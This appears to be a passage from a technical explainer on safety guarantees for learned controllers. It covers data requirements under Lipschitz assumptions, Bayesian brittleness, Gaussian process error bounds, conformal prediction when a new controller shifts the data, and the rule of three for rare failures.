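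Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, treat the general case by considering all the functions in the assumed class that fit the data. The best prediction lies in the middle of this set, and its distance from the furthest member is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. If the class contains every function, that distance is infinite however many measurements there are.

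### The price of a slope limit

Even when an assumption makes a certificate possible, obtaining it can require too much data to be practical. A drone's state has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Suppose each variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the residual has a Lipschitz constant of 1, where the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable. The engineer tolerates an error of up to 0.1, and the measurements have no noise.

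Each measurement then covers every state within 0.1 of it in each variable. Five values per variable (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) cover the whole range, so twelve variables require 5¹², or about 244 million, measurements. At fifty measurements a second, collecting them would take 57 days of flying. Halving the tolerated error raises the number of measurements to 10¹², which would take 634 years.

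Placing the measurements more cleverly doesn't reduce the number needed. With fewer measurements, some state is more than 0.1 from all of them. The distance to the nearest measurement is then a function that is zero at every measured state and more than 0.1 at that one. Its negative fits the data equally well, and no single prediction at that state is within 0.1 of both. *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (2019) gives the general rule that the minimum number of measurements is the number of neighbourhoods of radius 0.1 needed to cover the domain. With ordinary straight-line distance, these neighbourhoods are balls, and covering the cube takes at least 749 billion of them.

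These figures are for predicting the residual everywhere. A drone that follows one route needs accurate predictions only near that route, which is why the controllers in the experiments worked with far less data.

### Smoothness and structure

A stronger assumption is that the residual is smooth as well as limited in slope. By Krieg and Ullrich's rates, halving the error in twelve dimensions takes about 4,096 times as many measurements with a slope limit alone, but only about eight times as many if the first four derivatives all have known limits. This factor still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

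The number of measurements needed to guarantee a small error can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even if every derivative of every order is at most 1. The proof that Krieg and Ullrich sketch uses a weighted sum of 64 fixed functions of twelve variables. Requiring the sum to be zero at a measured input gives one linear equation for the weights, and with only 63 such equations, some weights that are not all zero satisfy them all. Some function in the class is therefore zero at all 63 measured inputs and reaches 1 elsewhere, so 63 measurements guarantee no smaller error than none at all. For 100 variables, the corresponding number of measurements is about 10¹⁵.

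Knowing the function's structure usually helps more than knowing that it is smooth. The table shows how much different assumptions reduce the count for twelve variables, an error of 0.1 and no noise.

| Assumption about the residual | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of 1 | 244,140,625 |
| Lipschitz constant of 0.5, because known physics accounts for the rest | 531,441 |
| Lipschitz constant of 1, and only three known variables matter | 125 |
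| Lipschitz constant of 1, and each variable has a separate effect that adds to the others | 49 |
| Linear, and zero when all variables are zero | 12 |

*Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) argues that functions in real problems often have such structure. But data that suffice if an assumption is true may not reveal that it is false. Each of the 49 measurements in the fourth row changes at most one variable from its value at the centre of the cube. The function (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) also respects the slope limit and is zero at all 49 points, yet it reaches 0.25 when both variables are at their maximum. Drones have similar interactions between variables, for example between height and rotor thrust near the ground.

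### A prior that is almost right

Enough data will correct an inexact prior, under suitable conditions, if the model has finitely many parameters, one setting of them is true and the prior does not rule that setting out. If no setting is true, the posterior typically settles on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may be wrong about what matters for safety. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of fitting a normal distribution to data from another distribution. The fit gets the mean and variance right but can underestimate the probability of a six-standard-deviation event by a factor of 14 million.

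Their main result concerns models that are only slightly wrong. They allow each distribution in a model to change by a small amount, measured by total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. They prove that such changes can move the posterior estimate of any chosen quantity to either end of the range that the prior considered possible. They call this brittleness. It holds for any amount of data and any permitted change, however small, provided that:

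- the outcomes are continuous, so that the probability of a reading in a small interval shrinks to zero with the interval
- the readings are precise enough, with the required precision depending on the size of the permitted change.

For example, an engineer assigns a prior probability of 99.9 per cent to mild gusts and 0.1 per cent to severe gusts. The sensor reads 0.300 newton-metres, and that exact reading has a probability of 0.001 under either hypothesis. The reading does not help distinguish between them, so the probability of severe gusts stays at 0.1 per cent.

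If we cut the probability of that one reading under the mild hypothesis to one billionth and spread the difference over the other readings, no event's probability changes by more than 0.001. But the reading is now a million times more likely under severe gusts than under the mild hypothesis, and the posterior probability of severe gusts jumps to 99.9 per cent.

One objection is that nobody would choose this model, since it requires knowing the reading in advance. Owhadi and colleagues reply that whenever one checks how sensitive a conclusion is to the prior, the worst prior depends on the data, so the objection would rule out all such checks. In *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014), Owhadi and Scovel also study a form of sensitivity that does not depend on particular data. If a prior excludes the truth, moving a tiny share of its probability onto the truth barely changes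 the prior, but with enough data the posterior then converges to the truth instead of staying away from it.

Another option is to forbid models that make the observed data very improbable, but the upper limit on a risk can still rise after data are collected. Owhadi and colleagues consider the chance that a quantity between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.75, when the engineer knows only that its mean is 0.375 on average. Before any data, that chance is at most 50 per cent. If the permitted models may differ from a reference by up to a factor of 2 in the probability they give the data, the upper limit after precise data is 80 per cent. With a factor of 10, it is 99 per cent. A tolerance of 10 per cent on each reading compounds, so the limit is 87 per cent after ten readings and over 99.9 per cent after fifty. With no tolerance, the limit stays at 50 per cent, but nothing can be learned because every permitted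 model gives the data the same probability.

The result concerns the worst of all small changes, so it does not show that Bayesian predictions are usually wrong. Owhadi and Scovel remark in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) that it is not unique to Bayesian methods. The result also depends on how the size of a change is measured. A narrow gap in a distribution barely affects total variation but can greatly increase Kullback–Leibler divergence. The claim that a prior is nearly right therefore supports a guarantee for a controller only if the engineer can state in what sense it is nearly right and prove the guarantee for every model that close.

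*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) reduces the sensitivity by conditioning on data that resemble the observed data instead of on the exact values. In practice, this often amounts to raising the likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the altered gust model gives severe gusts a posterior probability of only 0.4 per cent. Learning is also slower, because ten independent measurements then count as much as one would at full power. Owhadi and colleagues likewise suggest that coarse models may be safer than sophisticated ones when information is limited.

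### Kernel settings chosen from the same data

A more ordinary misspecification occurs whenever a controller fits the length scale of a Gaussian process to its data. Suppose two readings of the wind torque, 1 radian apart, are both 0.5 newton-metres. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the data are most probable if the length scale is infinite, which makes the torque constant. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.07 everywhere, even far from the data. But the data are only eight times less probable with a length scale of 0.3, for which the standard deviation midway between the readings is 0.94. Using only the best-fitting length scale ignores this alternative and its larger uncertainty.

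In *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, Hadji and Szábo (2019) prove that, for a slightly modified squared-exponential kernel, fitting the scale by maximum marginal likelihood gives overconfident intervals for a large and representative class of functions, so the problem is not confined to unlucky data. Widening the intervals by a logarithmic factor fixes this, but only under further restrictions on the function. *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020) warns that intervals which become trustworthy in the limit of unlimited data may not be trustworthy with finitely many measurements, so guarantees of this kind may be of little use for a controller's first flights.

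Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, prove a bound that allows for unknown length scales. The engineer supplies a prior over them, and Bayes' rule gives a range that contains the true ones with probability 1 − δ. The bound then uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scales in the range, multiplied by a factor that covers all the others:

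γ ( β + 2‖y‖/s )

Here β is the largest scaling factor needed for any length scale in the range, ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements, and s is the noise standard deviation. γ is the square root of the product, over all inputs, of the ratio of the longest to the shortest length scale.

This factor is very large. For one input, a range from 0.5 to 2 gives γ = 2. A hundred readings of 0.5 with s = 0.1 make the second term 100, so the factor exceeds 200. With 21 inputs and the same range for each, γ alone is about 2 million. Capone and colleagues therefore did not use the calculated factor in their experiments. They kept only the cautious choice of length scales and set the square of the factor to 2 for every method, which as printed means 1.4 standard deviations. The table gives the share of test outputs outside the bound. The "fully Bayesian" method averages over many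 possible settings.

| Data | Measurements | Ordinary Gaussian process | Fully Bayesian | Capone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 21 inputs | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Robot arm, 21 inputs | 10,000 | 97% | Not computed | 1% |
| House prices, 13 inputs | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| House prices, 13 inputs | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |

On the robot arm, the improvement is large, and extra data hardly helped the ordinary method. On house prices, all three methods got worse with more data, possibly because the test as printed compares noisy outputs with a bound meant for the noise-free function, and this bound narrows as data come in. Either way, the experiments support the cautious length scales but not the theorem, which also assumes that the engineer has chosen the right family of kernels and a correct prior over its settings.

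Capone and colleagues know of no direct equivalent for a fixed function with a bounded RKHS norm, and consider this a strong argument for the Bayesian approach. Scampicchio and colleagues recommend non-Bayesian bounds when a robust safety guarantee is required. This advice better fits the worst-case meaning of safety, but the engineer still doesn't know the kernel or the norm. Scampicchio and colleagues also describe a later Bayesian bound, based on Student-t processes, that tolerates outliers better than the bound by Lederer and colleagues but is looser.

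### Computing whether safe learning is possible

A computer can sometimes determine whether an engineer's stated assumptions are enough to certify safety. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) begins with a set of dynamics that the engineer considers possible. The machine may start from a state only if every member of the set would keep it inside the safe region. Each measurement removes the members that contradict it, which can make more states safe to try.

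Suppose a linear system has two state variables, and both must stay between 1 and 3. The next state is Ax, where x is the present state and A is an unknown matrix. The engineer knows that the diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2 and the off-diagonal entries between 0 and 1. The true matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

1. At first, only the state (1, 1) is safe to try. The largest possible next value there is 2 + 1 = 3, and any other permitted state could exceed the limit.
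2. The machine tries it and moves to (1, 2). The first row of A must then be (1, 0), and the entries of the second row must add up to 2.
3. This makes the state (2, 1) safe. Its next first value is 2, and its next second value lies between 2 and 3.
4. The machine tries it and moves to (2, 3). Only the second row (1, 1) fits, so A is now known exactly.

A plan fixed in advance would have failed here, because only one state was safe at the start. If the diagonal entries could have been as large as 2.1, even (1, 1) could have led to 3.1, so no state would have been safe and the algorithm would have reported that safe learning was impossible.

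Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this answer is exact when linear inequalities describe both the safe region and the possible matrices. The algorithm learns A whenever some sequence of safe measurements can determine it, and otherwise certifies that none can. It needs at most one measurement per state variable, so at most twelve for the drone if its dynamics were linear.

The proof applies to noise-free measurements and covers one step at a time, so the machine has to be restarted from a chosen state after each step. Ahmadi and colleagues can also compute the exact set of safe states when the noise is bounded, and for some nonlinear systems. Checking safety for all future steps is much harder, and is NP-hard even for a known linear system, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Their algorithms therefore find a smaller set of states that is guaranteed to be safe.

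A finding that safe learning is impossible depends on the engineer's set of possible dynamics. The true dynamics may still be harmless, and the engineer may be able to show this by using other evidence, such as the machine's mass, to shrink the set. If the set leaves out the true dynamics, a finding that safe learning is possible does not guarantee safety on the real machine.

### The least information that prevents a violation

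A controller can avoid the next violation without knowing the dynamics everywhere. In *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) ask how little it needs to know to do this. They consider a continuous-time system whose velocity is an unknown drift plus the effect of the control input.

They prove that the current state alone is not enough to keep the machine in the safe set, even if the effect of its inputs is known exactly. At the edge of the set, for any input, some possible drift is strong enough to push the machine out. But under their assumptions, a record of the last instant, however short, is enough. If the carriage is at its limit and moving outwards at 0.2 metres a second while its motor pushes inwards at 0.1, the wind must be pushing outwards at 0.3. Since the wind changes continuously with position, an inward push of more than 0.3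 turns the carriage round at once, without any information about the wind elsewhere.

The amount of data does not grow with the number of state variables. This is consistent with the impossibility argument because other assumptions replace the missing data. The controller must observe its velocity exactly and react immediately, and its inputs must be strong enough to overcome any drift and act directly on every state variable. A pendulum fails the last condition because its motor changes the angular velocity but cannot change the angle directly. The carriage that moves in steps of up to 0.3 metres does not satisfy the assumptions either, because it can land in the middle of a narrow bump without having detected its edge. For machines with limited power, Ray and colleagues propose starting the correction some distance before the limit, but the engineer has to choose that distance.

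### Testing the assumptions

Measurements can refute an assumption. For example, if two exact readings at states 0.1 apart differ by 0.5, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 5. But as with the RKHS norm, no number of readings can prove that an assumed bound of 5 or more is large enough.

A broader test is posterior predictive checking, which Owhadi and colleagues mention as a possible safeguard against brittleness. The engineer generates artificial data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data, using statistics related to the quantity of interest. If the real wind has gusts twice as strong as any in a thousand artificial data sets, the model is probably wrong. If the two look alike, that is some evidence for the model, because a wrong model might have failed the test.

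Passing a test is stronger evidence for a model if a wrong model would probably have failed. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the wind has a bump 2 centimetres wide somewhere on the 2-metre rail. A hundred exact readings at random positions would all miss the bump 37 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the probability of a bump falls to 27 per cent, and after a thousand readings that find nothing it is about 0.004 per cent. For a bump a hundred times narrower, however, a thousand readings that find nothing lower the probability only from 50 to 48 per cent. To treat a thousand readings as strong evidence, the engineer therefore has to assume that bumps are not that narrow. For a bump of a given height, this assumption is again a limit on slope.

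The test must also be safe to run. Random positions on the rail include those where a bump would push the carriage off, so during learning the engineer can test only states that already have a certificate. A simulator removes the danger, but its results apply to the real machine only if it includes whatever causes the bump. Engineers therefore often have to support the assumption with physical knowledge, such as the greatest force the wind could exert on a carriage of that size.

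## Guarantees when a new controller changes the data

Conformal prediction does not require a prior, a kernel or a bound on the RKHS norm. It sets the width of a prediction region from the model's errors on held-out data. It works with any model, but a poor model produces a wide region.

Suppose the carriage on its rail has a learned model of the wind. An engineer runs it 99 times and records each run's score, which is the largest error in the predicted wind at any step. The engineer wants a bound that holds in 95 per cent of runs. For N calibration runs and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.12 metres, there is a 95 per cent probability that the largest error in the next run will be at most 0.12 metres.

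This is because the new run, if it is of the same kind as the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the runs are ranked by score. Its score therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 lowest, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, k would exceed N, and there would be no finite bound.

Each score covers a whole run, so the guarantee also covers a whole run. A controller can use the 0.12 metres in place of β posterior standard deviations in a barrier function or a tube.

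The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026, *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*). Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. Wear in a motor violates it, because later runs then differ systematically from earlier ones.

The 95 per cent is an average over possible sets of calibration runs as well as over new runs. An unlucky set of 99 runs can produce a bound that is too low, and there is a 2.5 per cent chance that the bound will hold in fewer than 90 per cent of future runs. To be 95 per cent confident that the bound will hold in at least 95 per cent of future runs, an engineer needs to set it at the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th, according to the rule that Cherenson and Panagou use.

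### Coverage on average and in each situation

Suppose 4 per cent of the carriage's runs take place in a storm. The bound could fail in every storm run and in about 1 per cent of the others, and still hold in 95 per cent of runs overall. Statisticians call this figure marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the share of runs in a particular situation for which the bound holds, and for storm runs it would be zero.

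An engineer who knows that storms matter can calibrate for them separately. This takes at least 19 storm runs, or about 475 runs in all if the engineer has to wait for storms to happen. But there may be other rare conditions that nobody has thought of, so 95 per cent coverage at every exact input would be better.

No method can usefully achieve this without assumptions about the distribution. Vovk proved in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (2012) that, when inputs vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee must give an infinitely large region at almost every input, at least 95 per cent of the time. As with the unvisited states in the previous section, the data cannot show whether outputs behave differently at one exact input, because that input almost never occurs twice.

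*The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) considers a weaker requirement, coverage in every group of situations that makes up at least a certain share of the total. A crude way to meet it is to make misses so rare that a group would still have enough coverage if all of them fell within it. For 95 per cent coverage in every group with a share of at least 4 per cent, the overall miss rate can be at most 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2 per cent. This takes at least 499 calibration runs, and with exactly 499 the bound is the largest error among them. The paper proves that no distribution-free method can do substantially better than this crude one.

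### A bound that changes the controller

Engineers usually want an error bound so that they can design a better controller. The new controller visits different states, so its runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. For example, the original, cautious controller might have kept the carriage near the centre of the rail, while the new one also uses the ends, where the wind may be stronger. Engineers could calculate a new bound from new runs, but using it to redesign the controller would change the data again.

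*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller becomes unsafe because of its calibrated bound. A machine starts at a random position x between 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. The model predicts that its velocity equals the input u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, so the machine moves in the opposite direction from the prediction.

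1. During calibration, the input is always −0.3. The machine moves away from the limit, and every run is safe. In 90 per cent of runs, the error in the predicted velocity never exceeds 1.34.
2. The engineer puts this bound into a barrier function, which then requires an input of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. If the model's error stays within the bound, this input keeps the machine from crossing the limit.
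3. The real machine moves towards the limit at a speed of at least 1.34 and crosses it in every run. The prediction error is now always above 2.5, so the coverage has fallen from 90 per cent to zero.

An engineer would probably notice that the calibrated bound was more than four times as large as the input. But the conformal calculation does not compare the two, and it was correct for the controller that produced the data.

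### Reweighting, widening and smaller steps

Researchers have three main ways of carrying a guarantee over to a new controller.

**Reweighting** counts each calibration run in proportion to its density ratio, like importance weighting in regression. If the old controller brakes hard in 10 per cent of runs and the new one will do so in 50 per cent, each calibration run with hard braking counts 5 times and each of the others counts 0.56 times. The new run also has a weight, and the method treats its error as infinite because that error is unknown.

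If 10 of the 99 calibration runs had hard braking and the new run will also have it, the new run carries 4.8 per cent of the total weight. The 95 per cent bound is then the largest of the 99 calibration errors. If the new controller braked hard in 60 per cent of runs, such a run would have no finite bound.

Errors in the estimated ratios also invalidate the guarantee, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control*. Even known ratios become extreme over long runs, because the ratio for a run is the product of the ratios for its steps. If every action in a run is 1 per cent more likely under the new controller, the ratio after 1,000 steps is about 21,000.

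**Widening** makes the region large enough for every distribution within a certain distance of the old one. Suppose the new controller changes the probability of any event by at most 2 percentage points. A bound with 97 per cent coverage under the old controller then has at least 95 per cent under the new one, so the engineer takes the 97th smallest of the 99 scores. If the change could be 5 points or more, no number of runs would give a finite bound.

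The engineer has to know the size of the shift. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people's movements depend on something a vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. To reduce the shift, a generative model produces artificial trajectories for the observed density, and the planner calibrates on these instead of on old data from different traffic. The planner then widens the region to allow for the remaining difference between artificial and real trajectories. In simulation, this led to fewer safety violations than a planner calibrated once on the original data. The guarantee still depends on a bound on that difference.

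**Smaller steps** keep the new controller close enough to the old one for the old data to remain informative. Prinster and colleagues combine smaller steps with reweighting, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues combine them with widening.

### Conformal Policy Control

The method of Prinster and colleagues mixes two policies that choose actions at random with known probabilities. One is known to be safe enough, and the other has been optimised for performance but is untested. The mixture moves as far towards the optimised policy as the safe policy's data allow.

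In the table, a drone chooses between three landing speeds. The safe policy has made 1,000 landings, and the engineer will accept a hard-landing rate of up to 10 per cent.

| Speed | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Ratio | Hard landings so far | Mixed policy, limit 2 | Mixed policy, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | 0 of 900 | 50% | 37% |
| Medium | 9% | 30% | 3.3 | 9 of 90 | 45% | 56% |
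| Fast | 1% | 50% | 50 | 5 of 10 | 5% | 7% |

The mixed policy depends on a limit c on the likelihood ratio (β in the paper):

mixed probability ∝ min( optimised probability, c × safe probability )

With a limit of 2, the three values are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.02, which add up to 0.40. Dividing each value by this total gives the probabilities in the table. The division raises all three, so fast landings become five times as likely as under the safe policy, rather than twice as likely. The mixed policy approaches the safe one as c falls and the optimised one as c rises.

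To choose c, the algorithm reweights the 1,000 landings for each candidate limit and estimates the rate of hard landings. To allow for the next landing, it adds an imaginary one that has the largest possible weight and counts as hard. The estimate is 7.5 per cent with a limit of 2, 9.9 per cent with a limit of 4 and 10.8 per cent with a limit of 5, so the algorithm would stop just above 4. The fully optimised policy would land hard about 28 per cent of the time.

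The algorithm searches upwards from the smallest limit and stops as soon as the estimate exceeds the permitted rate. Picking the most ambitious policy that looks safe would favour policies whose estimated risk is too low by chance, which is the same bias as in planning.

The drone can then follow the mixed policy by rejection sampling. It draws a speed from the optimised policy, accepts it with a certain probability, and otherwise draws again. With a limit of 4, it always accepts slow and medium, and accepts fast 8 per cent of the time. It needs about 1.9 draws per landing. This procedure doesn't require computing the sum that normalises the probabilities, which matters when there are too many actions to list, such as all possible protein sequences.

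#### What the theorem guarantees

The abstract promises that the method enforces the user's risk tolerance, but the theorem allows somewhat more risk. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the tolerance α is below one half, the expected loss is at most:

α + (1 − α) ε

Here ε measures the relative change in the chosen limit c when a different observation is left out of the calibration data. If ε is 0.02 and the tolerance is 10 per cent, the guarantee is 11.8 per cent.

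The theorem also requires exact weights, which depend on every possible order of the data and take too long to compute. The implementation treats all past policies as a single mixture and uses the largest weight found in a sample, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it.

#### The experiments

Three computer experiments test policy control itself. In the first, a Gaussian process selected training records from three datasets, on robot-arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. It favoured records with uncertain predictions, which were more likely to violate an artificial constraint. Policy control kept the violation rate at its target of 20 per cent while the prediction error fell. In some cases, the error ended up lower than without control.

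The second used a small language model with 14 million parameters to improve sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals were soon infeasible. Policy control kept this rate down. With tolerances above 60 per cent, the model found slightly better sequences than it did without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

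The third was a search for the maximum of a function of two variables with an unknown feasible region. The violation rate stayed well below the 40 per cent target, whereas a standard method's rate exceeded it at all three settings tested.

Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method that filters false claims out of medical answers written by a language model. It kept the average share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

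These results show that the method can control an average rate under realistic optimisation. But tolerances of 20 to 60 per cent, while acceptable for wasted laboratory tests, are too high for crashes. A tolerance of 0.1 per cent would need far more data, because the imaginary worst-case observation alone would account for the whole tolerance unless it carried less than a thousandth of the total weight.

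#### The assumptions

The starting policy must have a true risk no higher than the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues argue that this is a weak assumption, since any existing policy with an acceptable risk will do. That is reasonable for a machine that has been in service for years, but an engineer with a new machine needs another method, such as those in the earlier sections, to find the first safe policy.

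The environment must be stationary, meaning that the distribution of situations the policy faces and the risk of each action in a given situation stay the same. This is a strong condition for a moving machine, because each action affects the next state. For example, a drone that descends faster also meets different states later in the descent. The assumption is more plausible if one "action" is the choice of a whole manoeuvre from a starting state that the policy does not influence.

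The action probabilities must also be known, and neither policy may rule out an action that the other can take. Most controllers in the earlier sections always choose the same input in the same state, so an engineer would first have to add randomness to them.

Prinster and colleagues state that the guarantee is marginal. It can help users decide whether to deploy a policy across many situations, but is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a given situation. In the example, a fast landing is still hard half the time, no matter how rarely the mixed policy chooses one.

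### Updating a controller in stages

Other people may also react to a new controller. If a car drives more assertively, pedestrians step further aside, and a region calibrated on their earlier behaviour no longer contains their paths. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this by changing the controller in stages. It keeps the car outside a tube of radius r around the pedestrian's predicted path. The first radius must be large enough to be safe, and each stage then has three steps:

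1. Drive many times with the current controller and record the largest prediction error in each run.
2. Compute a conformal bound q from these errors. It is valid for the current controller only.
3. Choose the smallest new radius that is at least q plus the furthest the pedestrian's path could move because of the change in controller.

The third step is circular, since the new radius determines the new controller. If the path can move by at most κ metres for each metre of change in the radius, and κ is below 1, the smallest valid radius is:

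(q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q is at most r

(q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q is larger than r

With r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 metres. Shrinking the radius by 0.96 metres could move the path by up to 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres, and adding this to q gives 1.04 metres. If q stayed at 0.8 metres, the next radius would be 0.85 metres.

If the planner can find a path outside the tube, the theorem guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence in the calibration, that at least 90 per cent of runs with the next controller are safe. To get this confidence from 1,000 runs, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the 939th smallest error. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 901st.

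In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at or above the 90 per cent target. Setting each new radius to q without the extra allowance made coverage drop to almost zero in the early stages, and it recovered only once the radius had settled. Coverage also collapsed when the radius was fixed after one calibration, at about 0.54 metres.

In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five updates, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. The simulation is weak evidence about safety, because no method caused a collision and the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The researchers also calibrated a radius for each of the five drones and used the largest, saying that this guarantees safety for all five at once. But if each drone stays within its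 tube in 90 per cent of runs, all five might do so in as few as 50 per cent. Scoring each run by the worst error among the five would avoid this problem.

#### The limit on how people react

The method makes no assumption about the distribution of pedestrians' paths, but it needs Lipschitz constants for how strongly a pedestrian's movement depends on the car's. The paper's formula for the resulting sensitivity can be extremely cautious. For a simulation in which the car and the pedestrian stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the formula implies that changing the car's speed by 1 metre a second could move the pedestrian by about 190 metres, even though the run lasts five seconds and the simulated car can push the pedestrian at no more than 1 metre a second.

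A usable value of κ therefore has to come from a better analysis or from data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity, but measurements alone cannot give an upper limit on a slope. In the drone simulation, κ was 0.6. The safety theorem allows that value if it is a true limit, but the proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below one third.

#### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

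The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies the same update to controllers that use barrier or Lyapunov functions. Here the score is the dynamics model's largest error during a run, and the radius is the margin for model error in the barrier or Lyapunov condition. The calibration runs need not all be safe at first, but the engineer again needs Lipschitz constants, this time for the true dynamics, the model and the controller. The resulting sensitivity limit grows exponentially with the length of the run.

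In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze of 17 round obstacles. The table shows how often the margin covered the model error; the target was 90 per cent.

| Method | Runs in which the margin was large enough | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Update with allowance for the new controller | 99.8% | 100% |
| New margin set to the latest bound | 87.2% | 100% |
| Margin calibrated once | 66.8% | 100% |

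The robot needed the allowance to reach the target, but would have been safe without it in this maze. In a pendulum test, calibrating once also worked well, while a controller with no margin failed to stabilise the pendulum.

This paper's theory treats the dynamics as deterministic, so only the starting state is random. A 90 per cent guarantee then means that up to 10 per cent of starting states may lead to failure, and a machine that starts from one of them will fail every time.

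Unsafe runs and the risk of a misleading calibration also accumulate as the controller is updated. A stage with 1,000 calibration runs at 90 per cent safety may include 100 unsafe runs. Each calibration has a 5 per cent chance of being misleading. After 20 updates these chances sum to 100 per cent, so the union bound no longer guarantees that every controller met its target.

Cherenson and Panagou extend the approach to teams of robots, whose errors depend on one another. They give each mission a single score. For example, if one of five robots is allowed to exceed its error limit, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. The robots in a mission can then influence one another in any way, as long as the missions are independent.

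### Adaptive methods and long-run error rates

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), does not assume exchangeability. After every step, the method widens its prediction region if the region missed the true value and narrows it slightly if it did not. For a target miss rate of 5 per cent, one miss raises the region's nominal coverage by as much as 19 successes lower it. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 5 per cent for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses.

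This guarantee concerns an average over time, so a useless rule can satisfy it. A region that includes everything for 19 steps and nothing on the twentieth has a miss rate of exactly 5 per cent, but it never helps a controller. Rahaman and colleagues note that such guarantees do not ensure safety at each point in time. The method also widens its region only after a miss, which is too late if the miss led to a collision.

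The average miss rate can take a long time to settle. With a typical step size of 0.005, the proven limit after 1,000 steps allows a miss rate of up to 24 per cent, and that limit takes about 20,000 steps to come within one percentage point of the target. At fifty steps a second, that is nearly seven minutes of driving. Even if exactly 5 per cent of the first 1,000 steps are misses, all 50 could occur in the same second, for example while the car is crossing a junction.

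## Rare failures and the data needed to rule them out

Many of the guarantees described so far allow failures in 1 to 10 per cent of cases. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure every few seconds is far too high for a car, which drives for thousands of hours among other people.

### One step, one run or a lifetime

Suppose a self-driving car makes a new plan every ten seconds, and each plan has a failure probability p of 0.001. The expected number of failures in n plans is np, so the car fails on average once every 1,000 plans, or about every 2.8 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n plans is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

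The last column of the table applies this formula to someone who drives an hour a day for fifty years, which takes 6.6 million plans.

| Failure probability per ten seconds | Average driving time between failures | Chance of at least one failure in fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.8 hours | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 12 days | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 years | 48% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 32 years | 6% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 317 years | 0.7% |

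With an error bound that holds at all times at once, the risk does not grow with driving time, because the residual is a fixed function that past measurements still describe.

Other people's behaviour is not fixed in this way, because each driver the car meets may do something new, however much data the car has about earlier drivers. If each new driver has some chance of breaking a bound, the bound will eventually fail, so that chance must be small enough to make a failure unlikely over the whole period of use. Bounds set by hard physical limits, such as the strongest braking that tyres allow, are an exception because no driver can break them.

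### The rule of three

Suppose a car completes n independent plans without a failure. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. At 95 per cent confidence, the record rules out every p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The largest p that remains satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on p is 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

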